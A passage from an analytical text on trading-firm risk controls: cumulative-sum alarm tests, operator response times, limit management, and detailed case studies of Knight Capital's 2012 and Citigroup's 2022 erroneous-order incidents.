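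The test also helps with diagnosis. Bourazas dates the start of the change to the reading after the sum was last at zero, which in this example is the first minute. An operator who sees that the change began at 10:02 can check what else happened then.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook on quality control, gives average delays for a cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5. It compares them with the delays for a fixed limit at three standard deviations and for a cumulative sum that starts at h/2 instead of zero. All three methods detect falls as well as rises.

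| Change in the average, in standard deviations | Readings until alarm: fixed limit | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum starting at h/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With one reading a minute, the cumulative sum detects a change of one standard deviation in about 10 minutes, compared with 44 for the fixed limit, and produces fewer false alarms. The fixed limit is faster than the ordinary cumulative sum for changes of three standard deviations or more, so many users run both. The higher starting value suits a strategy just restarted after a repair. It triggers the alarm sooner if the repair failed, but produces slightly more false alarms.

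A firm that worries only about rises can drop the test for falls, which roughly doubles the time between false alarms. Bourazas gives an approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund, for the average number of readings between false alarms in such a one-sided test:

[e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / 2k²

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the average interval between false alarms is about 940 readings, or 105 false alarms a year, which is close to the earlier example. Raising h to 6 cuts the number to about 38 a year, and raising it to 7 cuts it to about 14. Each step adds only about two minutes to the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation, because the delay grows almost linearly with h while the interval between false alarms grows exponentially.

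With one real fault every two years, about 0.5% of alarms indicate a real fault at a threshold of h = 5, 1.3% at h = 6 and 3.4% at h = 7. If stopping requires at least a 1% chance of a real fault, the firm could send an alert when the sum passes 5 and suspend the strategy when it passes 7. After the alert, the operator would have a few minutes to look for a harmless explanation before the suspension takes effect.

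The published delays are calculated for independent readings, but busy minutes in a market tend to follow busy minutes. In Bourazas's example, a test designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings gives one every 38 when consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and run the test on the prediction errors. Higher volatility also causes more false alarms. The same test gives one about every 15 readings if the standard deviation doubles while the average stays the same. Trading firms should therefore treat the published values of h as a starting point and count the alarms the test would have given on their own past records.

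### How long a person takes

A correct alert may still come too late for a person to act on. The response has five steps. The times below are assumptions for a staffed desk, and a firm should replace them with times measured in its own drills.

| Step | What has to happen | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The monitor processes the reading and displays a message. | 5 seconds |
| Notice | The operator sees it among other messages. | 20 seconds |
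| Diagnosis | The operator looks for an ordinary explanation. | 2 minutes |
| Authority | Someone entitled to stop the system agrees to do so. | 1 minute |
| Cancellation | The exchange removes open orders and the firm blocks new ones. | 5 seconds |

The total is three and a half minutes, counted from when the reading crosses the threshold. Any delay in the cumulative-sum test is added to that. The European rules' five-second limit for alerts covers only the first step, and faster software would save little of the total.

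Diagnosing a fault and getting authority to act take up six-sevenths of the time. A firm can shorten diagnosis by showing the likely causes beside the alert, including recent software changes. It can almost remove the authority step by deciding before a fault occurs who may stop what. FIA wants exchanges that provide a kill switch to register which staff at each firm may use it, and wants the tool to warn those staff of the consequences.

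Cancellation is normally quick. But if an algorithm stuck in a loop has used up its message allowance, and the exchange counts cancellations against that allowance, the firm can't withdraw its orders. FIA says that an exchange should never reject a cancellation because of a message limit. Cancellation can also be slow for a customer who trades through a broker's system and loses the connection to it, because brokers typically can't pass an automatic cancellation on to the exchange. The customer then has to ask the broker to cancel the orders by hand, which could take minutes.

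The operator's response time determines how early an alert has to come. If the operator takes three and a half minutes to respond and a strategy can add at most $5,000 of exposure a second, it can add $1.05 million in that time. To keep the strategy under a $4 million limit, the firm has to alert the operator by $2.95 million, or about 74% of the limit. An alert at 80% would leave only 160 seconds. If the strategy can add $50,000 a second, it could add $10.5 million before the operator finished responding, so no alert level would be early enough.

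### Which faults need an automatic stop

A firm can apply the same comparison to any fault by estimating how long the fault would take to use up the room left under a limit. Suppose the limit is $4 million, the firm already holds $2 million, and the share price is $50.

| Fault | Time to use the remaining $2 million | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An order for 50,000 shares instead of 500 | As soon as it fills | A hard block |
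| A loop sends 100 orders a second, each for 100 shares | 4 seconds | A hard block on exposure and an automatic suspension |
| An algorithm buys 1,000 shares a second | 40 seconds | A hard block on exposure and an automatic suspension |
| An algorithm buys 1,000 shares a minute more than planned | 40 minutes | The operator, after an alert |
| A strategy keeps an extra $100,000 of shares each night | 20 trading days | The operator or risk staff, after a daily review |

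A better-prepared operator would still be too slow for the first three faults, because responding would take a minute even with no authority step and only 30 seconds for diagnosis. The last two faults leave plenty of time, and a person can find explanations that an automatic rule would miss, such as a customer who asked for faster buying. In those cases, a needless automatic stop has a cost and saves very little.

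Exchanges have their own automatic stops, but these don't always give people time to respond. FIA describes short pauses that follow a sudden price move and usually last no more than a few seconds, which is long enough for other algorithms to react but not for an operator. Longer pauses, known as circuit breakers, can last a few minutes, so an operator might finish a diagnosis during one. But market price movements trigger these pauses, and a firm can build up a ruinous position without moving the price far enough.

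No one reviews an automatic stop before it happens, so the signal alone must be strong enough to justify it. The 0.1% alarm in the earlier example would justify a stop that costs $5,000 but not one that costs $50,000. Firms can therefore automate small stops on fairly weak signals and reserve a full shutdown for strong ones. FIA leaves trading firms to set their own automatic limits on repeated trades, because the right number of repetitions depends on the strategy.

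After an automatic suspension, the operator still has to decide whether to restart the strategy. Diagnosing a fault is safer during the suspension because the strategy can't send more orders. But the operator's time is still limited, because the firm remains exposed to price changes on what it already holds and losses from missed trading add up.

### Changing a limit

When markets are volatile, harmless price moves trigger hundreds of blocks, traders lose business, and someone widens the limits. This may be the right decision that morning, but it becomes a problem if the wider limits stay in place after the market calms down. In the earlier price example, a limit of 80 cents is four standard deviations on the turbulent day and sixteen after the market returns to normal. An order 60 cents from the market price would then pass without a warning. Citigroup had left one of its limits at 15% when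 it sent its erroneous orders in 2022.

A temporary increase in a limit should expire automatically, so that keeping it requires a decision. Firms can also prepare separate limits for normal and stressed markets, with a written test for switching between them. FIA asks exchanges to publish their criteria for judging a market to be stressed, and a firm's own operators need equally clear criteria.

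Automatic recalibration is only a partial solution. Suppose software sets the price limit from the last 60 trading days, and the standard deviation was 5 cents on 55 of them but 20 cents on the five days of one turbulent week. The standard deviation for the whole period is 7.5 cents, so the limit will be 50% too wide for an ordinary day until the turbulent week drops out of the data almost three months later. Removing that week from the data restores the normal limit but leaves the firm unprepared for the next turbulent week.

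ESMA expects firms to test their pre-trade controls after a major change in market conditions that could make the controls ineffective, and regards testing after every recalibration as good practice. It also lists new thresholds, alert triggers and kill-switch logic among the changes that may call for retesting an algorithm. Firms must record and approve any material change. These expectations seem proportionate, since a one-digit change to a limit can matter as much as new code and takes far less effort to make.

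Traders know their strategies best, but they shouldn't control the limits alone. FIA recommends that, wherever possible, authorised staff independent of trading manage changes to position limits. ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set pre-trade controls together, with support from IT. Firms should thoroughly review a hard block's settings before loosening it. ESMA allows firms to leave soft blocks to traders who have been trained to set them.

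The case for independence holds even if traders are careful. In the example with one alarm, a trader experiences 98 false alarms a year and a real fault once every two years, so nearly all of that trader's experience favours a looser limit. ESMA wants firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the figures when they review that control. Those counts measure false alarms well but contain little information about misses. Replaying recorded trading days with artificial faults added would measure misses better, though only for faults that somebody thought to add. The frequency of real faults is even harder to estimate. If they occur at random, a firm that averages one every two years has a 37% chance of going two years without any, so two quiet years are weak grounds for loosening a limit.

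## Why did Knight Capital trade in error for 45 minutes with staff watching?

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit. The account passed that limit almost as soon as the market opened, yet Knight kept sending orders for about 45 minutes and ended up with positions more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares, and it handled orders for many retail brokers. According to the SEC, Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US stocks. The SEC's order against Knight is the fullest public description of that morning, although its purpose was to establish which rules Knight had broken. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

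### How a retired function came back

The fault was in a router called SMARS, which took parent orders from other parts of Knight's platform and split them into child orders. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to start a programme for retail orders, and Knight had written new router code so that its customers could take part. Orders for the programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no setting that selected which function the router ran. Knight reused a flag that had once switched on an older function, Power Peg.

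Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. When in use, the function had counted the shares filled for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The function could still be activated, but it would now keep sending child orders after the parent was filled. This did no harm for seven years, presumably because nothing set the flag that activated it.

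Knight began installing the new code on the router's eight servers in stages on 27 July 2012, and a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes the error to a deployment script that failed silently, but the SEC mentions no script, only a technician who did not copy the code.

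When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Suppose a customer wanted 500 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time. A working router would stop after the fifth fill, but the eighth server kept buying. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

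In this way, 212 small retail orders became more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Each order led to an average of nearly 19,000 executions. The average execution was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of individual orders would have helped little.

jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* calls the untested change of 2005 the biggest failure and the missing second check in 2012 perhaps the least serious. There is a good case for that ranking. Any firm that updates eight servers by hand will miss one eventually, and a Power Peg with a working count would have stopped once it had filled each customer's order.

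### What the error cost

Knight finished with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Most of the damage came from closing these positions. Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that Knight's own buying had pushed prices up, and it then had to sell at lower ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. Shares in one small company, Wizzard Software, rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before.

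The first estimate of the loss was $440 million, more than Knight's revenue for the previous quarter. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) puts the final figure at $461.1 million. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million, according to Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012), and within a year it had merged with a competitor, GETCO.

### The emails before the open

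Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the erroneous trading began. Some customers had sent orders for trading before the official open, and these also reached the router. At about 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to work out what was wrong.

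According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as automated alerts that "went untreated", which makes it sound as if operators had ignored an alarm. It recommends better discipline in sorting alerts, but that doesn't help with a message nobody has classed as one. The SEC instead suggested a procedure to include the messages in Knight's system monitoring, which it thought could have prevented the whole event.

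The message's wording may not have helped either. Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier, so a reader who knew the name might have been reassured to read that it was disabled, and anyone else would have learned very little. The message reported an error but not its consequence or what to do about it, so it would not have counted as an alarm in the process industries.

The SEC's order doesn't settle whether similar emails had arrived on other mornings. John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large web systems, raises this question in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), and also asks whether the recipients trusted the messages. Leaving them unread was a reasonable habit if staff had received harmless ones for years, but it is harder to excuse if these were the first in years.

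### What staff could see after the open

Once trading started, senior staff noticed that something was wrong. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed a large volume of positions building up in an account called the 33 Account. This account temporarily held several types of position, including fills that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. A router that keeps buying after its orders are full produces such fills. But because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell what the accumulating positions were or where they came from.

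PMON gave the staff little help. They had to remember the limits themselves, and it produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures became inaccurate just as the positions were growing fastest. And it was not connected to order entry, so breaching a limit could not stop orders.

Knight's final positions, long and short together, came to about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second if spread evenly over the 45 minutes. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. The SEC does not say how the positions grew from minute to minute, and they probably grew more slowly at first. But even at a hundredth of the average rate, the account would have reached its limit in about 80 seconds, less than half the three and a half minutes assumed earlier for a staffed desk to respond. An automatic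 block could have kept the account under its limit, but no operator could have reacted in time.

People outside Knight noticed quickly too. *Nanex* (2012), a blog post quoting the market-data firm Nanex, describes alarms going off on hundreds of stocks from the opening bell. Several of those stocks were trading more than 100 times a second. The head of the NYSE said that the exchange contacted Knight within minutes. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the call came at about 9:35. The report also said that Knight's traders and supervisors had trouble finding which of their systems was at fault. Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*, said that staff went through eight sets of software before they found the faulty one.

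The market's safeguards did little to stop Knight. Trading paused in only five stocks, according to the Daily Maverick (2012), and a pause in one stock did not prevent Knight from buying or selling the other 149. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's notice, quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as crediting the circuit breakers with limiting the impact, and she may well have been right about those five stocks. The Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging* reported that the exchange later identified irregular trading in 148 stocks and undid some trades in just six.

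### Why the repair made things worse

Staff had just introduced new software, so it was the obvious place to look for the fault. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

The repair went wrong because the flag had been reused. Orders for the retail programme were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", which ran the retail function in the new code but Power Peg in the old version. The seven healthy servers therefore began running Power Peg, as the eighth already was. If the eight servers shared these orders evenly, which the SEC does not say, the repair raised the proportion handled wrongly from one in eight to all of them.

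It is hard to blame the staff much for restoring the previous version, which is a standard response to a bad software release. Allspaw asks in Kitchen Soap whether anyone should be surprised that they tried it. The old version had also run safely for years, but the incoming orders had changed. To return to the old code safely, Knight would also have had to stop those orders or clear their flags. To know that, someone would have had to remember what the flag did before 2003.

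The more serious problem was that Knight tried the repair while the router was still connected to the market. If staff had disconnected it first, their wrong guess would have delayed the repair instead of producing more unwanted trades. The SEC does not say when the removal happened. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reports a New York Times analysis of trading in all NYSE stocks, which found that it was 12% above its recent average in the first minute, 116% above it in the third, and about six times the average at its peak at 9:58. A peak that late would fit a repair that made things worse, but the figures include everyone's trading, so they can't establish when the removal happened.

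### When to disconnect

Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to a serious incident. It relied mainly on its technology team to find and fix the fault while the market was open. The SEC concluded that these staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Guidance on when to disconnect is important because a team without it will naturally try to find the cause first. To find the cause, Knight's staff had to go through eight sets of software. They could have disconnected knowing only that the firm was accumulating shares nobody had ordered, and senior staff had most of that information when the market opened.

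Under the stopping rule from the previous section, the case for disconnecting was strong. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Suppose a needless disconnection would have cost $5 million (an invented figure) in lost business and angry customers. At 9:35 there were 40 minutes and about $410 million of losses still to come, so disconnecting was worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above 5 / 415, or about 1.2%. By then positions were piling up in the 33 Account and the exchange was on the phone, so the chance was far higher.

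The next table applies the same averages to different stopping times.

| Trading stops at | Unwanted positions | Loss, if it grew in step with them |
|---|---|---|
| 9:35 | $0.7 billion | $51 million |
| 9:45 | $2.2 billion | $154 million |
| 10:00 | $4.4 billion | $307 million |
| 10:15 | $6.65 billion | $461 million |

The early figures are probably too high, because trading seems to have built up over the first half-hour and a small position is usually cheaper per share to sell than a large one. If so, an early disconnection would have saved even more than the table shows.

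Nobody at Knight had this table at 9:35. Their position figures were late, and most of the loss would appear only when the firm sold. Knight's buying was also pushing up the prices of the shares it already held, so a screen that valued them at the latest price could have made the position look much better than it was. A technician would have been weighing an uncertain loss against the certain disruption of cutting off customers, on a day when the firm was launching a new service. The guidance therefore has to exist beforehand. With a rule such as "disconnect the router if unmatched fills exceed $10 million and nobody can explain them within a minute", nobody has to estimate the final loss under pressure.

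### Did people fail to act, or did they have nothing to act on?

The case against Knight's staff is that the erroneous trading continued for half an hour or more after they knew something was wrong. According to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, some employees noticed the erratic orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to managers. One former high-speed trader said he would have been surprised if the problem had lasted even a minute or two, and several traders elsewhere asked why nobody had used an off switch.

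It isn't clear that Knight had a kill switch. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) lists the lack of one among the causes, along with the lack of any safeguard against runaway trading loops. The SEC found, more narrowly, that Knight had no procedures to halt the router in response to the router's own abnormal activity. Accounts also differ on who ended the trading. The Wall Street Journal reported that the exchange called several times and then decided to shut Knight off, while the SEC says only that Knight stopped sending the orders.

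The flaws in the design are better documented. Knight checked orders at several earlier points, including its customer interface and its order management system, but it had no adequate check on what left the router. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the first surplus child order. The router had a price limit, set at 9.5% from the best price in the market, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders. Knight's position limits also did not count unfilled orders. Knight already used automatic shutdowns in one trading group, whose strategies stopped when they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

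Allspaw warns against reading any of this as an explanation. He argues that the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, and that a list of what people failed to do doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time. Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. A commenter on his post replied that hindsight had nothing to do with it, because in 2010, two years before the accident, the SEC had required risk controls at the point where orders reach the market.

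Both are partly right. Allspaw's objection is a good one for the emails and the repair, where reasonable people could have done the same. It is much weaker for the missing check on the router's output, because the rule was already in force and people could have recognized the danger without foreseeing Power Peg.

The two readings also apply to different periods. Before the open, staff had a written error message but no reason to treat it as an alarm, and in the first minute or so the trading was too fast for anyone to contain. Both were failures of design. From about 9:35, people knew enough to disconnect the router, and the delay after that accounts for most of the loss. Even this delay was not quite a failure to act, because staff repeatedly tried to repair the router when they needed to disconnect it, and Knight had never told them when to stop attempting repairs.

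### An earlier loss of $7.5 million

Knight had lost money to a similar problem less than a year before. In October 2011, it used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. When trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using the test data to generate automated quotes. The mistake cost Knight nearly $7.5 million.

Knight restricted the system to market hours, added a check of the test data to the checklist for such exercises, and made the system stop quoting after it received an execution. These changes would probably have prevented the same accident from happening again. The SEC criticized Knight for not considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons, and for having no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

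The firm's formal reviews had the same weakness. In 2011 the compliance department led an assessment that mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, a method unlikely to reveal missing ones. The reviewers did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not stop an order. Staff also disagreed about whether some later reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed.

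The third change after the 2011 loss is the most frustrating in retrospect, because it was in effect an automatic suspension. Knight added it to the system that had just lost money but not to the router. The same rule would not have suited a router, which is supposed to keep trading after a fill, but a rule that suspended the router once fills exceeded the parent order would have caught Power Peg within moments.

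## Why did Citigroup's monitoring teams miss its erroneous orders in 2022?

Knight's staff had no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's London trading firm had hundreds of alerts and two teams to read them, but neither team noticed that one of the firm's traders was selling $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake. The trader found the error first and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after they began trading.

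Two British regulators later fined the firm and published detailed accounts. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on the morning of the orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, also covers four years of earlier warnings.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

It was a public holiday in Britain, but most European exchanges were open. A client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. The trade would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices. To hedge part of that risk, a trader planned to sell shares, starting with $58 million of European ones. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was not working, so the trader used the order entry system directly.

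The trading system accepted the size of a basket either as a dollar value or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system built a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the size, but in the one field that was wrong. That field should have multiplied the units by the index's last closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that a minus sign is easy to overlook, and on a sale it may even have looked natural. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total. A blank field would have been much safer, because the trader would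 have had to look at one of the others.

### A box of 711 warnings

At 08:56 the order system showed 711 warnings in a single box, with 18 visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were for hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. Reading the whole list at two seconds per warning would have taken almost 24 minutes, longer than the entire incident.

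The most important warning came from the desk's soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million. This basket was more than 4,000 times that size. The warning was at the bottom of the list and gave no total, only a note that the index data needed to calculate one was missing.

Linklaters thinks traders may have become used to dismissing the box, and there is some evidence for this. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a similar box just before a small loss, and explained that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody was checking whether overrides of soft blocks in this system were appropriate. On a holiday morning with a data feed down, another box full of warnings may have seemed routine.

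A final confirmation box then showed that 291 orders were still going ahead, with a total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. Habit is a less satisfying explanation for this click, because the figure was correct and no long list hid it. The same click would have confirmed a basket of any size. If the system had required the trader to type in the total value, the intended $58 million would not have matched.

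### What each control stopped

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system. It rejected seven because data was missing or markets were closed, and began selling the rest, worth $189 billion, in slices over the day. The slicing limited the damage, because the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it had received when the trader cancelled the orders.

| Control | What happened | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
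|---|---|---|---|
| Value field on the order screen | It showed −58 million because a price was missing. | 0 | $0 |
| Hard blocks on each share order | They stopped orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares. | 58 | $248 billion |
| Soft blocks | The trader overrode them all. | 0 | $0 |
| Final confirmation | It showed $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. | 0 | $0 |
| CitiSmart's entry checks | They rejected orders with missing data or closed markets. | 7 | $7 billion |
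| Alerts for orders above $25 million | The covering desk did not escalate them. | 0 | $0 |
| Automatic suspensions | Four controls halted orders that had begun to trade. | 242 | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | It ended the orders still running at 09:10:30. | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about $418 billion of the basket, or 94%, but the checks that relied on someone reading a number or a message stopped nothing until the trader noticed the error.

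The suspensions took effect only after trading had begun, so they were less complete than their total suggests. By the end, 283 of the 284 orders had sold at least some shares. But a suspended order did no further harm while the monitoring staff were looking elsewhere, whereas one that had only triggered an alert kept trading.

The $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold was still 24 times the intended basket, and the bank lost $48 million. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4%, and Fortune (2022) reported a 7.9% fall in Sweden's main index. The British regulators say only that the falls coincided with the selling. In *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, blamed the orders for disrupting the market.

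### The missing limit and the forgotten one

Citigroup's European desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but Citigroup had not extended it to Europe. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added one 11 days after the incident occurred.

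A $4 billion limit is still 69 times the intended $58 million, so it would allow a basket ten times too large, or even one of $1.4 billion, the amount that reached the market that morning. The limit catches errors like typing into the wrong box, but smaller mistakes need other controls.

Citigroup had a better-suited control, but it did not cover these orders. A hard block stopped any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily volume if it went straight to an exchange, but not if it went through CitiSmart's algorithms. The block would have stopped every order in this basket. Because its limit depends on each share's normal trading volume, it can also catch much smaller errors in rarely traded shares.

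The $2 billion limit on individual share orders was too high to block the average order in the erroneous basket, which was about $1.3 billion. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days after the incident.

CitiSmart also suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. The limit had been 5% since 2015. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the Electronic Execution desk raised it to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. With the higher limit, CitiSmart suspended only eight of the orders, worth $2.4 billion. A 15% limit for individual shares does little when the wider market has fallen 4%. Both regulators concluded that the old limit would have reduced the selling, but it could not have prevented it, because prices had to move by 5%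 first.

### The desk on cover

Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk normally monitored orders from the firm's own traders. It was understaffed, and one role had been vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it. Its staff had scheduled leave on 2 May, so at 08:48 it handed its monitoring to the Electronic Execution desk. The erroneous basket reached CitiSmart less than nine minutes later.

The execution desk was a sensible choice for cover in that it already used the same monitoring application. However, it mainly followed orders from outside clients and did not ordinarily monitor suspensions of orders from Citigroup's own desks. The FCA describes the arrangement as a "general understanding" about who would take over. A team that takes over in this way gets the responsibility without the experience of watching those orders every day, so it may not know whether a normal morning brings five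 large-order alerts or fifty.

In six seconds, the application displayed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. This was an alarm flood by the process industry's standard, and nobody could have read the alerts one by one. Reading each one was unnecessary, because the application showed that they all came from one desk and one trader. But the covering desk had to work out for itself the useful point, that a single trader had just sent 284 very large orders.

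The monitoring team escalated neither these alerts nor the suspensions that followed. Staff noticed the market falling when clients asked about it. They called other trading desks at Citigroup and searched newswires for an explanation, but did not at first connect the fall with one of the firm's own orders. A senior manager told them of the connection after the trader had cancelled the order. Checking the screen they were covering, which showed the orders, would have taken less time than calling around, though it was reasonable to look for outside news because one trader rarely causes a sudden fall across Europe.

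The desk had missed an important alert in the same application before. In May 2018, an exchange rejected both the purchase and the sale in a paired trade, and staff did not see the alert for the sale until after the closing auction. They had already resubmitted part of the purchase, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The application did not link the two orders or rank alerts by value, and Citigroup's review recommended ranking the alerts.

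The PRA thinks that, with a prompt response on 2 May, the trader could have cancelled immediately, while the FCA says only that escalation may have led to an earlier cancellation. Suppose the covering desk had stopped the trading at about 09:00, three and a half minutes after the last of the 284 alerts, which is the response time assumed earlier for a staffed desk. If the algorithm sold at an even pace, it would have sold about $360 million by then, so a prompt response would have avoided roughly three-quarters of the selling. Much of the fall in prices might still have happened, because it came in the first five minutes.

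### The independent team

In 2018 Citigroup set up a separate team, e-Trading Risk and Controls, to watch independently for signs of a disorderly market. The team covered all asset types and used its own monitoring system, which received a selection of the trading systems' alerts. On 2 May this system filtered out all but eight of the alerts about the basket. The regulators call these both information alerts and suspension alerts, but the PRA gives the most specific count, reporting that the filter removed 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. A single line reporting 226 hidden suspension alerts would have been more informative than the eight that got through and taken up less of the screen.

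The team was also slow to respond. It emailed the execution desk at 09:31, about 34 minutes after the orders began trading and 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them. The desk had not acted on its own alerts either. Nobody replied to the email, and the controls team followed up four hours later. Email is a poor way to report a fault that can do most of its damage in 15 minutes, since the sender can't tell whether anyone has read it. A phone call to the trader would have reached the person best placed to recognise the error.

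Citigroup's German subsidiary had outsourced its monitoring system for algorithmic trading to the London firm, according to BaFin. The subsidiary remained legally responsible for its own trading system, but because it relied on the London firm for monitoring, it did not provide an additional independent check.

### How the trader found the error

At 09:07 the trader opened a different system, which showed the risk on the desk's positions, to check that a junior colleague had entered the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a long position of $1.075 billion, but the screen showed a short position of $800 million, mostly in European shares and growing quickly.

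The trader's check of the risk system was lucky, but it was a good check because it showed the result of the trading so far, whereas the order system's warnings had concerned limits, volumes and missing data. The trader also knew what the figure should have been, which neither monitoring team did. Even without knowing the intended size, though, the teams could have found $189 billion of orders from one trader suspicious.

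The trader returned to the order system, found the basket and cancelled it at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Even though the trader had entered the order, this took about three and a half minutes from opening the risk screen. If the $800 million short position consisted entirely of erroneous sales, the algorithm sold another $600 million in that time. Fortune reported that Citigroup said on the day that it had identified and corrected the error "within minutes". That was true, but the trader did this without help from the monitoring teams.

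### Why layers of oversight fail together

Firms add a second monitoring team expecting it to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each team misses 10% of faults. This rate and those below are illustrative, not estimates for Citigroup. If the teams' misses are independent, both teams miss 10% × 10% = 1% of faults.

Now suppose that 30% of each team's misses come from a cause that affects both teams, such as a failed data feed. That cause makes both teams miss the same 3% of faults (30% × 10%). Each team also misses another 7% for its own reasons, and these misses coincide by chance for about 0.5% of faults (7% × 7%). About 3.5% of faults now get past both teams, up from 1%, although each team still misses 10%.

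Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model. If m is each team's miss rate and β is the proportion of misses with a shared cause, then

**chance that both miss ≈ βm + [(1 − β)m]²**

The formula is useful for comparing ways to improve matters.

| Illustrative arrangement | Faults that every team misses |
|---|---|
| Two teams, no shared causes | 1.0% |
| Two teams, 30% of misses shared | 3.5% |
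| Three teams, the same 30% shared by all | 3.0% |
| Two teams, 10% of misses shared | 1.8% |
| Two teams that each miss only 5%, 30% of misses shared | 1.6% |

Adding a third team barely helps, because whatever makes the first two teams miss an error also affects the third. Reducing the share of misses due to common causes from 30% to 10% helps nearly as much as halving each team's miss rate, and may well be cheaper.

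Several of the failures at Citigroup shared a cause. Missing market data undermined both the trader's check of the basket's value and the soft block on its total. The execution desk had widened the price limit, was covering the service desk's alerts and received the independent team's email, so one overloaded desk could weaken three safeguards. The falling market then brought in client queries, so the error itself may have helped distract the people who were supposed to find it.

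An earlier incident shows more clearly how a control and its alerts can fail together. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a duplicate check in its order router, and a software bug also disabled the control against repeated orders. In May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second for one share. The monitoring teams received no alerts because the alerts came from the control that was off. The exchange noticed the orders instead, and the router had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it.

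The missing basket limit, the vacancy on the service desk and the independent team's filter seem to have been separate weaknesses that happened to matter on the same morning, 2 May. One broader explanation is that Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time. The PRA criticised it for never testing how an order would pass through all of them, including after a trader wrongly overrode a soft block. Such a test could have shown how few of the resulting alerts reached the independent team.

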